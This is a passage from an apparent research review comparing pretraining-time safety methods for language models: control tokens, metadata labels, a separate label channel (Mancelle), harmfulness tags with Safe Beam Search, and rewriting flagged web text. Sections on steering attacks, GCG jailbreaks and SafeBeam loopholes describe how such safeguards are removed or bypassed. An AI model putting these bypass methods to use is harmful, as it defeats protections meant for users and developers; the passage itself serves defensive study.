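The divergence measure has the opposite bias. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, it favors models trained the way GPT-3 was over those trained with the new methods. Suppose 2 percent of GPT-3's samples are insulting, and a small model matches GPT-3 perfectly except that it produces insults a hundred times less often. Its divergence would be about 0.07, worse than the 0 of a model that copied the insults too. Conditional training had the best trade-offs despite this bias, which strengthens the case for it on toxicity. But because the measure penalizes the intended change, it cannot show by itself how much ability a model loses.

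The researchers also chose each objective's settings, such as thresholds, using the same two measures they reported. This gives the five new objectives a small advantage over ordinary pretraining, which has no such settings. The advantage could hardly explain a thirteenfold difference, but it might affect closer comparisons between objectives. The error bars on GLUE come from repeating only the fine-tuning, so they leave out variation between pretraining runs.

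The researchers did not train any of these base models to follow instructions, so the experiments don't show whether the gains would survive that training or whether the developer would still need to supply the "good" token afterwards.

In his thesis, Korbak called the methods "far from being satisfactory solutions to the alignment problem", even for the models of the time. He worried, among other things, that a single number cannot represent what different people want. In two studies he cites, people judging model outputs agreed with one another only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

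### Larger tests since 2023

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of all these objectives on all three tasks with larger models. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues still described the 2023 result as obtained "on the 100M parameter scale". *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reuses the toxicity test, with 4,096 samples scored by Detoxify, but its labels identify a text's source, not its quality. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a much richer set of labels and tested whether they could steer it toward chosen concepts.

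The closest larger test, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), came out in the same month as the study by Korbak and colleagues. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters at NVIDIA. They divided the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then put a label written as an ordinary sentence, such as a statement that the text is a non-toxic post, in front of most samples that scored 0.5 or more and most that scored below 0.1. About 65 percent of the corpus had no label. The largest model was trained on up to 300 billion tokens, around 90 times as many as the 2023 models of Korbak and colleagues.

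The toxicity experiments measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. Compared with ordinary pretraining on the same number of samples, labeling training samples by toxicity reduced this chance by 60 percent at 357 million parameters, 64 percent at 1.3 billion and 70 percent at 8.3 billion. A filter that replaced toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 16 percent at the smallest size and 20 percent at the largest. Accuracy on five standard language benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most of the benefit depended on supplying the non-toxic label when the model generated text.

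This supports the 2023 finding on toxicity in a model nearly 70 times as large, and the advantage of labels grew with scale. But it covers only one of the three tasks, and it shares the original's main weakness, since Perspective API both labeled the training text and scored the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend that choice by citing a study in which the API's scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings. They also acknowledge evidence that the API is biased against marginalized groups.

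In one of their side experiments, deleting whole documents instead of replacing individual samples lowered the chance of a toxic continuation by only 4.6 percent and made the model worse at detecting biased language. Rathi and Radford similarly found that filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge from models as filtering documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The filter in the 2023 comparison also worked on whole documents. It was still the strongest alternative to conditional training, and a finer filter would probably have narrowed the gap on toxicity and personal data.

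## Toxicity labels in PaLM 2, source labels and richer control signals

In May 2023, three months after Korbak and colleagues published their experiments, Google released a technical report on PaLM 2, one of the strongest language models of the time. Google had used control tokens against toxicity in the model but published little about the method. An appendix to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, covers what leading developers left out about their own data. According to the appendix, Google's researchers identified toxic text with Perspective API, the classifier that Prabhumoye and colleagues also used, but did not give the unit of text they scored or the threshold. They gave no details on removing toxic text, and too few on the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method. Google did not disclose the size of the corpus, only that it was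 larger than the one for the first PaLM.

The effect of a toxicity label depends heavily on the unit of text it covers and the threshold for applying it. Korbak and colleagues applied a very strict cutoff to single sentences, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues applied a looser one to samples of 2,000 tokens, so a sample labelled non-toxic could still contain a rude sentence or two. Models trained on these two kinds of label would produce different text when asked for "non-toxic" output. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer thought toxicity tokens worth using, but not which unit or threshold it used.

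### Web addresses as labels

Labeling a corpus for toxicity requires running a classifier over all of it. Most web text already comes with its page address, which gives some of the same information because insults are more common on some sites than on others. CTRL used such source labels in 2019. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a team at Princeton University tested whether they also help a model learn faster.

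MeCo trains a model in two phases. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with the name of the site it came from, such as Wikipedia. The model reads the site name but isn't trained to predict it, because that slightly lowered scores in preliminary experiments. In the last 10 percent, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without the site name. The learning rate and the optimizer's internal state carry over from the first phase.

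The cooldown is there because a model can become dependent on its labels. The Princeton team trained four versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens each, then tested them without supplying an address:

| Training data | Average score on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| Plain documents only | 55.7 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90 percent of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
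| Addresses for the first 90 percent of training, then plain documents | 56.7 |

The model whose training text always included an address did much worse when tested without one. It scored 28.8 on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7 for the ordinary model. Doubling the length of the cooldown worked about equally well, but tripling it lost half of the gain.

An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The reported 33 percent reduction in tokens comes from this comparison and is the best case. The gain over ordinary pretraining was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at 3 billion and 8 billion. With other web corpora, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 and 1.1 points.

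Gains this small are sensitive to individual tasks. More than half of the one-point improvement in the main experiment came from a single test, OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points, while three of the other nine scores fell. The ordinary model's score on that test had been as high as 50.2 early in training but ended at 46.0. The team trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, it repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points, but this excludes variation from the first nine tenths. Still, the gain was positive at every model size and on every corpus, so it is probably real.

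The model learns faster even when the addresses are meaningless. When the Princeton researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. Topics that a language model wrote for each document, such as "gaming forum", gave 56.6. Cruder labels, such as the address ending "org", helped less and gave 56.2. The researchers suggest that the labels show which documents belong together, so that the model can concentrate on useful sources or organize what it learns, but they did not establish the mechanism.

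### Asking for Wikipedia to avoid insults

A developer can also supply a web address when the finished model generates text. The Princeton team reused the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues, sampling text with no prompt except Wikipedia's address at the start. The average toxicity score was several times lower than that of an ordinary model given no address. Nobody had labeled any text as toxic or harmless, and Wikipedia made up only about 0.25% of the training documents.

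Wikipedia's address also lowered the toxicity of the ordinary model, which had no special training but had presumably seen such addresses in its training text, though the effect was stronger in the MeCo model. The test shows that a request for an encyclopedia article rarely produces abuse. It does not show what happens when a user writes something hostile after the address, because the samples had no prompt. Wikipedia's address also steers the model toward everything typical of the site, whereas a "good" token specifies a single property, so the address would not suit a developer who wants a polite chat about car repair.

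A source label can make the model's answers better or worse. The team gave the model quiz questions without worked examples, preceded by the web address of either 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, or a trivia site. On a test of common sense, the model scored 53.6 with 4chan's address and 60.9 with the trivia site's.

The cooldown is meant to make the model work normally when nobody supplies a label. This is useful for general abilities such as answering quiz questions, but a model that works normally also writes insults about as often as the corpus does, because the last tenth of training uses the corpus as it stands. If a developer applied the same two phases to "good" and "bad" tokens, the tokens would become optional, but the model would probably lose much of their protection whenever somebody left them out. The Princeton team did not test this or study how the labels interact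 with later post-training.

### When labels help and when they hurt

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label: the web address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a combination of one of 24 topics, such as health, with one of 24 formats, such as knowledge article. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Throughout training, they left the label empty for a random 10 percent of the text so that every intermediate version of the model would work without labels.

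Only addresses made training faster, while quality scores and topic labels made no clear difference. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tasks, against 46.7 for the ordinary model, and it reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Adding quality scores to addresses lowered the average to 46.1, below the ordinary model's.

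These results partly conflict with those from Princeton, where topics worked as well as addresses. The Princeton topic labels were short phrases written for each document, while Fan and colleagues used 576 fixed combinations, which may have been too coarse. They also trained a model with the Princeton recipe, and it did no better than ordinary pretraining. They suggest differences in the data, models and test software as possible reasons. Developers therefore can't count on the 33 percent saving.

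The advantage of addresses also vanished when Fan and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompts: the model with addresses then scored 46.9 and the ordinary one 46.7. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had found a more extreme version of this effect in an artificial language. They generated sentences with five layers of grammar rules and two alternative rule sets at each layer, which makes 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the choice at one, three or all five layers. Half of the training sentences carried labels and half did not. In the test, the model received the beginning of a sentence without a label and had to finish it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct sentences:

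| Layers revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, the models that had learned from detailed labels failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues use the average over labels from the section on conditional training to explain this. For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and a label $j$ that nobody supplies,

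$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Training with labels makes it easier to learn $p(y \mid x, j)$, how to continue a text of a known kind. But the model gets less practice at $p(j \mid x)$, inferring the kind of text, because the label often states it. A long prompt contains enough information to compensate. To check this explanation, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the grammar from each model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five layers of labels.

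The experiment exaggerates the danger for real models. A short English prompt gives much more information about its source than five symbols of an artificial language, and the average next-token loss did not differ between the models. The improvement with long prompts was also modest, at most about seven percentage points. The finding matters for models whose users will leave the label out, but a developer who always supplies the label avoids the problem because the model does not have to infer the source.

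Fan and colleagues found another use for labels that don't speed up training. The developer runs the model twice on the same text, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$s_\gamma = s_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{none}})$$

Here $s$ is the score the model gives each possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. With $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, with $\gamma = 1$ it has its normal effect, and higher values push the output further in the same direction. In the imaginary corpus from the section on conditional training, "idiot" had a probability of 30 percent without a label and 0.7 percent after a "good" token. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, $\gamma = 1.5$ lowers the probability after the "good" token from 0.7 to about 0.09 percent and raises the probability after the "bad" token from 92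 to 98 percent.

Fan and colleagues used a language model to grade continuations of 50 health prompts on a 10-point scale. The average grade was 8.01 without the label for health articles, 8.26 with it and 9.07 when the label was amplified with $\gamma = 1.5$. An ordinary model didn't improve with the same treatment. On history prompts with the quality label, however, the ordinary model got better grades than the labeled one. Too much amplification can damage the content. With the label for fashion blogs and $\gamma = 4$, a model answered that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewelry. Fan and colleagues did not test whether amplified labels reduce harmful output.

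### Who controls the label

Castillo and colleagues argue that the factor $p(j \mid x)$ is also a security problem, because whoever writes the preceding text controls it. They illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose the mixture is half and half, and each sentence in a prompt is four times as likely to have come from Reddit as from Wikipedia. After three such sentences, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of Reddit, and the model will continue in that style even if the user wanted an encyclopedia entry. A long conversation can also drift this way without anyone intending it.

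A control token in front of the text helps only partly, because it shares a single input with the user's words. Chat models have the same weakness, and Castillo and colleagues think post-training comes too late to fix it. They estimate that post-training makes up about the last 1 percent of training tokens, and the model spends the rest learning to continue whatever text it receives.

They therefore built a model with two inputs. An ordinary decoder reads and writes the text, and a separate encoder receives only labels. The decoder uses the encoder's output at every layer, but no information flows back to the encoder, so a user's words cannot change how it represents a label. They trained the model, called Mancelle, with 3 billion parameters and with 412 million (Mancelle-400M).

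Castillo and colleagues needed more than two labels such as "good" and "bad", because a developer who picks a handful of labels before pretraining and later wants to control something else has to pretrain again. They took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable idea. They started with 65,536 features of a small Google model, Gemma 3. A language model discarded those that were inconsistent or too low-level, along with features that were very rare or very common, which left 16,261. The researchers checked 150 of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 80 percent. They then merged features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that best covered the corpus, which gave 844 meaning-based labels for the large model. The smaller model, which they trained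 before adding this last step, has 2,074.

The labels describe the upcoming text. Castillo and colleagues ran each segment of roughly 256 tokens through Gemma by itself, noted which units were active, and gave the encoder the most strongly active ones along with some inactive ones. The decoder thus learned to write a passage from a list of things the passage does and does not contain. The researchers varied the number of units from segment to segment so that the model would not rely on a fixed number.

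To make sure that the labels provided information the preceding text did not, they cut the training documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the pieces that followed. A page about volcanoes might then continue with a passage about tax law, which the model could predict only from the label. At these cuts, the inactive units came mainly from the passage that had originally followed, so the label also indicated what the text was no longer about.

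During generation, the label cannot be computed from the text that follows, because that text does not exist yet. The decoder therefore also learns to predict which units will be active in the next segment, and it uses these predictions as the next label when generating. The operator steers the model by blending chosen units into the predictions. Castillo and colleagues derived those units either from 144 examples, half of them about the desired concept, or from a one-sentence description that a small additional network translates into units.

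### Steering results and attacks

The main test comes from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The model must answer an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as terms from electrical circuits. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. When three people graded 150 replies, the automatic judge gave the same concept grade as a human grader 60 percent of the time, while the people agreed with one another 54 percent of the time.

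With units derived from examples, Mancelle-3B reached an average concept score of 1.31. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, two much better-trained models of about the same size, reached 1.19 and 1.21 with the concept in the prompt, a difference within the margin of error. The fairest comparison for the training data is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same steering conversations Mancelle-3B had seen after pretraining, with the concept written in the prompt. It reached 1.61, the highest score of any method. On steering strength alone, post-training did better than the separate channel.

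The order changed under attack. In one attack, a language model proposed up to eight successive additions to the user's message, each meant to make the model drop the concept, and kept those that worked. In another, the researchers trained a small model by reinforcement learning to write such additions. They counted a concept as removed if its score fell by at least 0.5 without much loss of fluency, and left out concepts that the method had never conveyed well in the first place. Both attacks used 50 of the 100 concepts, so the starting scores differ slightly from those above:

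| Model and steering method | Concept score before attack | After eight proposed additions | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on steered conversations, concept in prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on steered conversations, list of units in prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 11 of 33 |
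| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, concept in prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 37 of 39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, concept in prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 36 of 38 |

Ordinary prompting collapsed, as expected when the attacker can write a counter-instruction. The fine-tuned Pythia model still had the highest score after the first attack and fell behind only against the trained attacker, which brought it to 1.14 while Mancelle-3B stayed at 1.33. The gap widened when Castillo and colleagues used an attack that requires the model's weights. They added four artificial tokens, which were tuned by gradient descent and need not correspond to real words. Mancelle-3B then scored 1.06 and the fine-tuned Pythia model scored 0.56.

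Pythia had different pretraining data, so another comparison used an ordinary model with 399 million parameters, trained on the same data and with the same recipe as Mancelle-400M. Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after each attack on the model's input, while the best method on the ordinary model scored 0.83 or less. But the two models differ in two ways, since Mancelle had both labels during pretraining and a separate channel for them. Comparing Mancelle with a model that received the same units as tokens in its text throughout pretraining would isolate the channel's contribution, but neither ordinary control model of this size was trained that way.

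All the attacks also tried to remove something the operator had asked for. A developer worried about undesirable text must instead deal with users who try to add insults to a reply that should have none. A model that resists the first kind of attack could plausibly resist the second, but these scores do not measure that. The training text also consisted of web pages selected for educational content, which probably contain far less abuse than the raw web.

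### The price of the separate channel

Mancelle-3B is weak by current standards. It scored 35.0 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, against 38.6 for the fine-tuned Pythia model and 57.0 for Qwen, and its replies were less fluent than those of the prompted models. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small deficit against Pythia to repetition, because they labeled only 54 billion tokens and trained on them nearly ten times to reach about 500 billion. The corpus was small because labeling even that much text took 5 to 10 percent of the computing budget. They estimate that labeling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. Using web addresses as labels avoids this computation.

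The separation is also incomplete. When the model predicts its own next label, it uses the text, so a clever prompt could in principle change the label indirectly. The trained attacker could have used this method, because the researchers recomputed the predictions for every attacked prompt, but it made little use of it. Castillo and colleagues expect that a successful attack of this kind would need access to the weights.

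People who have the weights can bypass the channel more directly. Mancelle's decoder adds a learned vector for each token at every other layer, and an attack that also tuned these vectors removed most of the steering. Adding vectors to the model's internal state weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakened the steering methods applied to ordinary models.

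## Harmfulness tags and decoding that avoids them

Conditional training relies on someone to supply the right control token when the model writes. Maini and colleagues use a harmfulness tag, a special token that reads "potentially unsafe content", which the model predicts itself. During generation, software can check the tag's probability at every step and steer away from continuations where it is high.

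### Where the tags go

Maini and colleagues put tags only into text that their scorers marked as unsafe. Before each word after the first in an unsafe passage, they insert a tag with a fixed probability of 5 percent. In the coolant post from the first section, one tag might land before "coolant" and another before "first". The harmless words in a flagged passage are as likely to follow a tag as the insults are.

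Pretraining otherwise runs as usual, because the tag is ordinary text for the model to predict. Since the positions are random, even a perfect model can't guess where the next tag will fall. The best it can do is estimate whether the passage is one of the flagged ones and multiply by the insertion rate:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid s) = 0.05 \times p(\text{flagged} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far. In the section on conditional training, a similar factor, $p(\text{bad} \mid s)$, was an implicit part of the next word's probability. The tag lets us read it directly. If a model is 80 percent sure that it is inside a flagged passage, it gives the tag a probability of 4 percent. Under this formula the probability never exceeds 5 percent, so 4 percent is a strong warning.

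The flag applies to the whole passage, including words that haven't come yet, so the tag's probability is partly a forecast. It can rise after "Here is how to humiliate a beginner", before any humiliating text appears. It predicts the scorers' judgment, including mistakes such as the one about the robotic sunglasses.

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from its last layer, so training it to predict the tag should make that layer represent flagged and unflagged text differently. Sam and colleagues, largely the same team, tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. The probe was best at distinguishing safe from harmful web text in models trained with tags from the start of pretraining. But the probe's labels came from the same scoring rubric as the tags, so the result is little evidence about harms that the rubric misses.

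### Conditioning on a label and predicting a warning

Conditional training teaches a model to predict words given a label, while tagging teaches it to predict the label given the words. In conditional training, a "good" token is fixed before the first word, and its influence may fade as the text gets longer. With tagging, the model recomputes the tag's probability at every step from everything in the context, including the user's prompt and the last word it generated.

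However, a harmfulness tag doesn't itself change what the model writes, whereas a "good" token directly shifts the probabilities of the next words. In a tagged model, "idiot" stays as likely after "only a complete" as the corpus makes it, and separate software has to act on the tag.

Harmfulness tags are easy to confuse with conditional training. The forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* sums up safety pretraining as training on clearly marked examples of aligned behavior and then prompting for that behavior, which fits conditional training. Harmfulness tags mark harmful text instead, and they give developers no token for good behavior to put in a prompt.

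The two methods partly overlap. A conditionally trained model also learns to predict its control tokens, so a developer could use the probability of "bad" as a warning, but only at the start of each segment. And once a harmfulness tag is in the context, the model will tend to continue as flagged passages do, much as it would after a "bad" token.

On average, however, the first tag appears about 20 words into a harmful passage, so the model trains on many harmful openings with no label before them. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, nearly every bad segment followed a "bad" token. This difference is a reason to doubt that tags do much good without a decoder that uses them.

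### Safe Beam Search

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, and ordinary sampling does it by drawing one token at a time. Beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, extends each of them in several ways, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Maini and colleagues added a filter and called the result Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam. With $k$ beams, each step runs as follows:

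1. For each beam $y$, take the $N$ most probable next tokens and append each one in turn, which gives $k \times N$ candidates.
2. Compute each candidate's log-probability by adding the new token's to the beam's: $\log p(y, t) = \log p(y) + \log p(t \mid y)$.
3. Run the model on each candidate and look up the probability that the tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
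5. Keep the $k$ most probable of the rest as the beams for the next step.

At the end, the software returns the most probable beam.

In this invented example, a user has written that he opened the cap on a hot engine, and the software is choosing the second word of a reply that begins with "You". It keeps two beams and has four candidates. The log-probabilities are in base 10, so −1.0 means 10 percent.

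| Candidate | Log-probability | Tag probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You idiot | −1.0 | 0.30 | Dropped by the filter |
| You should | −1.2 | 0.02 | Kept |
| You clearly | −1.5 | 0.10 | Dropped by the filter |
| You could | −2.0 | 0.01 | Kept |

Half of four is two, so the filter removes the candidates with tag probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. "You should" and "You could" go on to the next step. Beam search without the filter would have kept "You idiot" and "You should". (A model trained with tags at 5 percent of positions would give much lower tag probabilities than these, but only their order matters.)

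The software looks only one token ahead, so when it drops a beginning that often leads to abuse, it also drops all the harmless ways of finishing it. For example, "You clearly" might have continued with "need to see a doctor".

### A relative filter

SafeBeam drops the half of the candidates with the higher harmfulness-tag probabilities, however low or high those probabilities are. If the user asks about the weather, every candidate may be below 0.01 percent, and the filter discards half of the good continuations over meaningless differences. If the prompt is so hostile that every candidate looks harmful, it still keeps the half with the lower probabilities. A fixed cutoff, such as dropping any candidate above 2 percent, would avoid both problems.

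But a fixed cutoff on the tag's probability would become less reliable as the reply gets longer. In training, a harmful passage rarely goes on for long without a tag, so the absence of tags is evidence that a text is safe. Suppose a perfect model, judging by the words alone, would put the chance that a reply is harmful at 50 percent. At the start, the model gives the tag a probability of 2.5 percent. After 60 words with no tag, and with the words just as ambiguous, it gives only 0.2 percent. Because the decoder keeps most tags out of the reply, the tag's probability would fall even if the reply got no safer. SafeBeam compares candidates of equal length, so a decline that affects them all alike doesn't change their order.

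One of the two loopholes in the published procedure arises because tokens are often fragments of words. If tags appear only before whole words, a candidate that stops mid-word gets a tag probability near zero regardless of its content, so "You mor" could be kept at a step where "You moron" would be rejected. Sam and colleagues describe placing tags at random token positions, which would close this loophole.

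The other loophole is that the model can generate the tag itself. Two tags never appear side by side in the training text, so a candidate that ends in a tag passes the filter. Such a candidate would seldom be probable enough to survive the last step, but it can happen. In their tests of SafeBeam, Sam and colleagues stopped generation whenever the model produced a tag, and they suggest that a product could then show a standard refusal.

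### How many tags, and keeping them through instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues inserted tags at 3, 5 and 10 percent of positions, in each case together with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The 5 percent version had the lowest attack success rate, which they attribute to a balance between sparse tags and a strong enough signal. They report only how the three versions ranked, not their attack success rates.

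It is plausible that a middle tagging rate works best, because a low rate leaves more harmful passages untagged and a high rate breaks up their sentences more often. The coolant post has 29 words, so a tag can go in 28 places. At a rate of 3 percent, 43 percent of passages this long get no tag, and the model trains on them as ordinary text. That share falls to 24 percent at a rate of 5 percent and to 5 percent at a rate of 10 percent. With only three rates tried, the best one could lie anywhere between 3 and 10 percent, and it probably depends on passage length.

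Instruction tuning poses another problem for the tag, because a model trained on thousands of untagged dialogues would likely learn that replies never contain one. Its tag probabilities would then fall toward zero in every conversation, and their ranking might become random. Maini and colleagues therefore included a small fraction (10 percent) of tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety training data. They kept the rest of the instruction-tuning data the same as for their other models.

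The association between tag and harm also seems to survive some later training without tags. After benign fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model complied with 23.0 percent of harmful requests, or 8.3 percent with SafeBeam. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning worked much less well (see the section on fine-tuning after pretraining).

### What the tests can attribute to the tag

For base models, the attack success rate was 28.8 percent with safety pretraining alone and 11.6 percent with SafeBeam added. Both drops are large, but they probably don't come from the decoder alone. The 23.0 percent above matches the rate that Maini and colleagues report for a model trained on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. If it is the same model, the drop to 8.3 percent combines the effects of tagged text in pretraining, tagged completions in instruction tuning and the new decoder.

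SafeBeam differs from ordinary sampling in its search method as well as its filter. Sam and colleagues compared top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the 10 most probable, with SafeBeam using 10 beams and replies of up to 256 tokens. Beam search doesn't draw at random, so it gives the same reply every time and rarely follows an improbable path. A model that has learned to refuse might therefore comply less often under any beam search, even without the filter. A run with 10 beams and no filter would show how much the tag contributes.

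They also attacked their models with GCG, an automated search that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model tends to begin its reply with "Sure". SafeBeam made some models much more resistant, depending on when in pretraining the tags first appeared. But the attack did not account for the decoder. An attacker with the weights could search for a string that raises the probability of "Sure" and lowers that of the tag, and the experiment did not test SafeBeam against such an attack.

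With SafeBeam, models that saw tags early in pretraining refused everyday requests slightly more often than models that saw them late, but a larger share of the replies they did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that early tagging ties the tag more closely to text that is actually unsafe, so SafeBeam removes less of the rest.

The effect on general ability is less clear. In the conference version of their paper, Maini and colleagues claim "no performance degradation on general tasks", but the benchmark table in the preprint covers four mixtures of training data and no model trained with tags. Sam and colleagues also report little loss of ability, but they do not state in their table whether the models had tags. Neither table shows how SafeBeam affects long answers in mathematics or programming, where dropping half of the candidates at every step might do more damage than in conversation.

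### The price of a special decoder

Looking up the tag's probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. SafeBeam takes much more because it needs that probability for every candidate. With 10 beams and 10 extensions of each, the model processes 100 candidates for every token of the reply, compared with 10 for beam search without the filter and one for sampling. A 256-token reply therefore takes 25,600 evaluations, compared with 256 for sampling. A server can run many of them in parallel, so the delay grows less than the total computation.

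Chat products usually show a reply while the model is writing it. That is difficult with any beam search, because the leading beam can drop out after the user has read it. A design that needs less compute would sample as usual, watch the tag's probability, and replace the reply with a refusal if the probability gets too high. It would need a fixed cutoff, which has the difficulty described above.

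Tag-avoiding decoding, whatever its design, protects only where the operator uses it. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls the decoder, so users can't turn the protection off through their prompts. But anyone who has the weights can sample in the ordinary way and block the tag from the output. They then have a model trained on the original harmful text, which a developer who rewrote that text would have kept out of the corpus.

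The lab has put its SafeLM models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The descriptions of the base model, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, and the instruction-tuned model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, cover scoring, rewriting and refusal training but not tags. The sample code loads the models with a standard library, and their file names include abbreviations only for rewriting, refusals and moral education. The downloadable models therefore appear to be the versions without the tags that SafeBeam relies on.

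## Rewriting harmful web text with safe framing

Rewriting, also called recontextualization (a name it shares with a fine-tuning method), removes the original wording from the corpus and tries to keep the facts, whereas harmfulness tags leave the wording in. Maini and colleagues rewrote flagged web pages to build SafeWeb, a public corpus of about 100 billion tokens.

### Choosing what to rewrite

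The pipeline handles each page according to its score on the 0-to-5 rubric from the first section. It leaves pages that score 0 unchanged, sends those that score 1 to 3 to the rewriter, and turns those that score 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first applied the rubric to a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Maini and colleagues treated its scores as the correct answers and tested other scorers against them. The pair they settled on, whose higher score counts, consists of the language model Qwen 2.5-7B and a much smaller embedding classifier, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and predicts a score from that list. The embedding classifier reads long pages in pieces and keeps the highest score, so one bad paragraph can decide the score for a whole page. The table shows the share of unsafe pages that each scorer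 caught, at two cutoffs:

| Scorer | Pages GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or more | Pages GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard, a Meta model for screening chats | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| Embedding classifier | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Higher score of the last two | 95.4% | 74.8% |

The pair lets few unsafe pages into the unchanged part of the corpus. It is worse at judging severity, and gives a quarter of the pages in the last column a score below 3. Most of those pages still go to the rewriter, but a page that should have scored 5 may go there too.

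The pair also flags more harmless pages than the embedding classifier alone. The most striking errors that Maini and colleagues report come from models they tested and rejected. One gave a 3, for "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity", to an article on rainfall forecasts for the Comox Valley in Canada. The article about robotic sunglasses got a 4, apparently because the model treated its opening joke, about a ball of fire that sends radiation at the reader, as a literal statement.

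*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides better evidence on the errors. It applied the embedding classifier released by Maini and colleagues to a different web corpus. The classifier scored 20.6 percent of documents from 1 to 3, so the rewriting rule would replace about one document in five. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, regraded a sample and lowered the score of 85 percent of the documents marked 3 and 98 percent of those marked 4. The audit did not cover documents marked below 3, which make up most of what the rewriter would receive.

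Rewriting a harmless text by mistake does more damage than deleting it. If the rainfall article goes to the rewriter, the prompt describes it as a very sensitive topic and requires an explanation of the danger, so the rewriter has to present a dry summer as dangerous. The forecast's figures may disappear, and the model learns that people discuss rainfall with warnings. The sunglasses article, which scored 4, would become a dialogue in which someone declines a request. The prompt for these dialogues requires the request to include "problematic elements from the original text", although the article has none.

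### The rewriting prompts

Maini and colleagues report using 12 prompts and print seven, which are for rewriting a text as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED talk, a conversation between parent and child, a conversation between two friends, or a video for YouTube Kids. The software picks a prompt at random for each text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, writes the new version.

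The instructions are nearly the same for every format. The rewriter must keep the central ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. The last rule addresses a weakness of warnings, since a language model can reproduce a sentence from its training data without the disclaimer that came two lines earlier.

All seven printed prompts also address middle school students, and most require an encouraging ending. This style suits a children's podcast but is odd for 100 billion tokens of training text, because the flagged pages include court reports, medical discussions and arguments between adults.

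Maini and colleagues revised their prompts several times before the rewrites kept the facts. The early prompts produced rewrites that left out details. Asking for a disclaimer followed by a rephrased text gave wordy results that still left things out. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. They also had GPT-4o write model answers and suggest changes to the prompts. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama in the original experiments, then chose the small version for the full run because it best balanced speed, fluency and depth.

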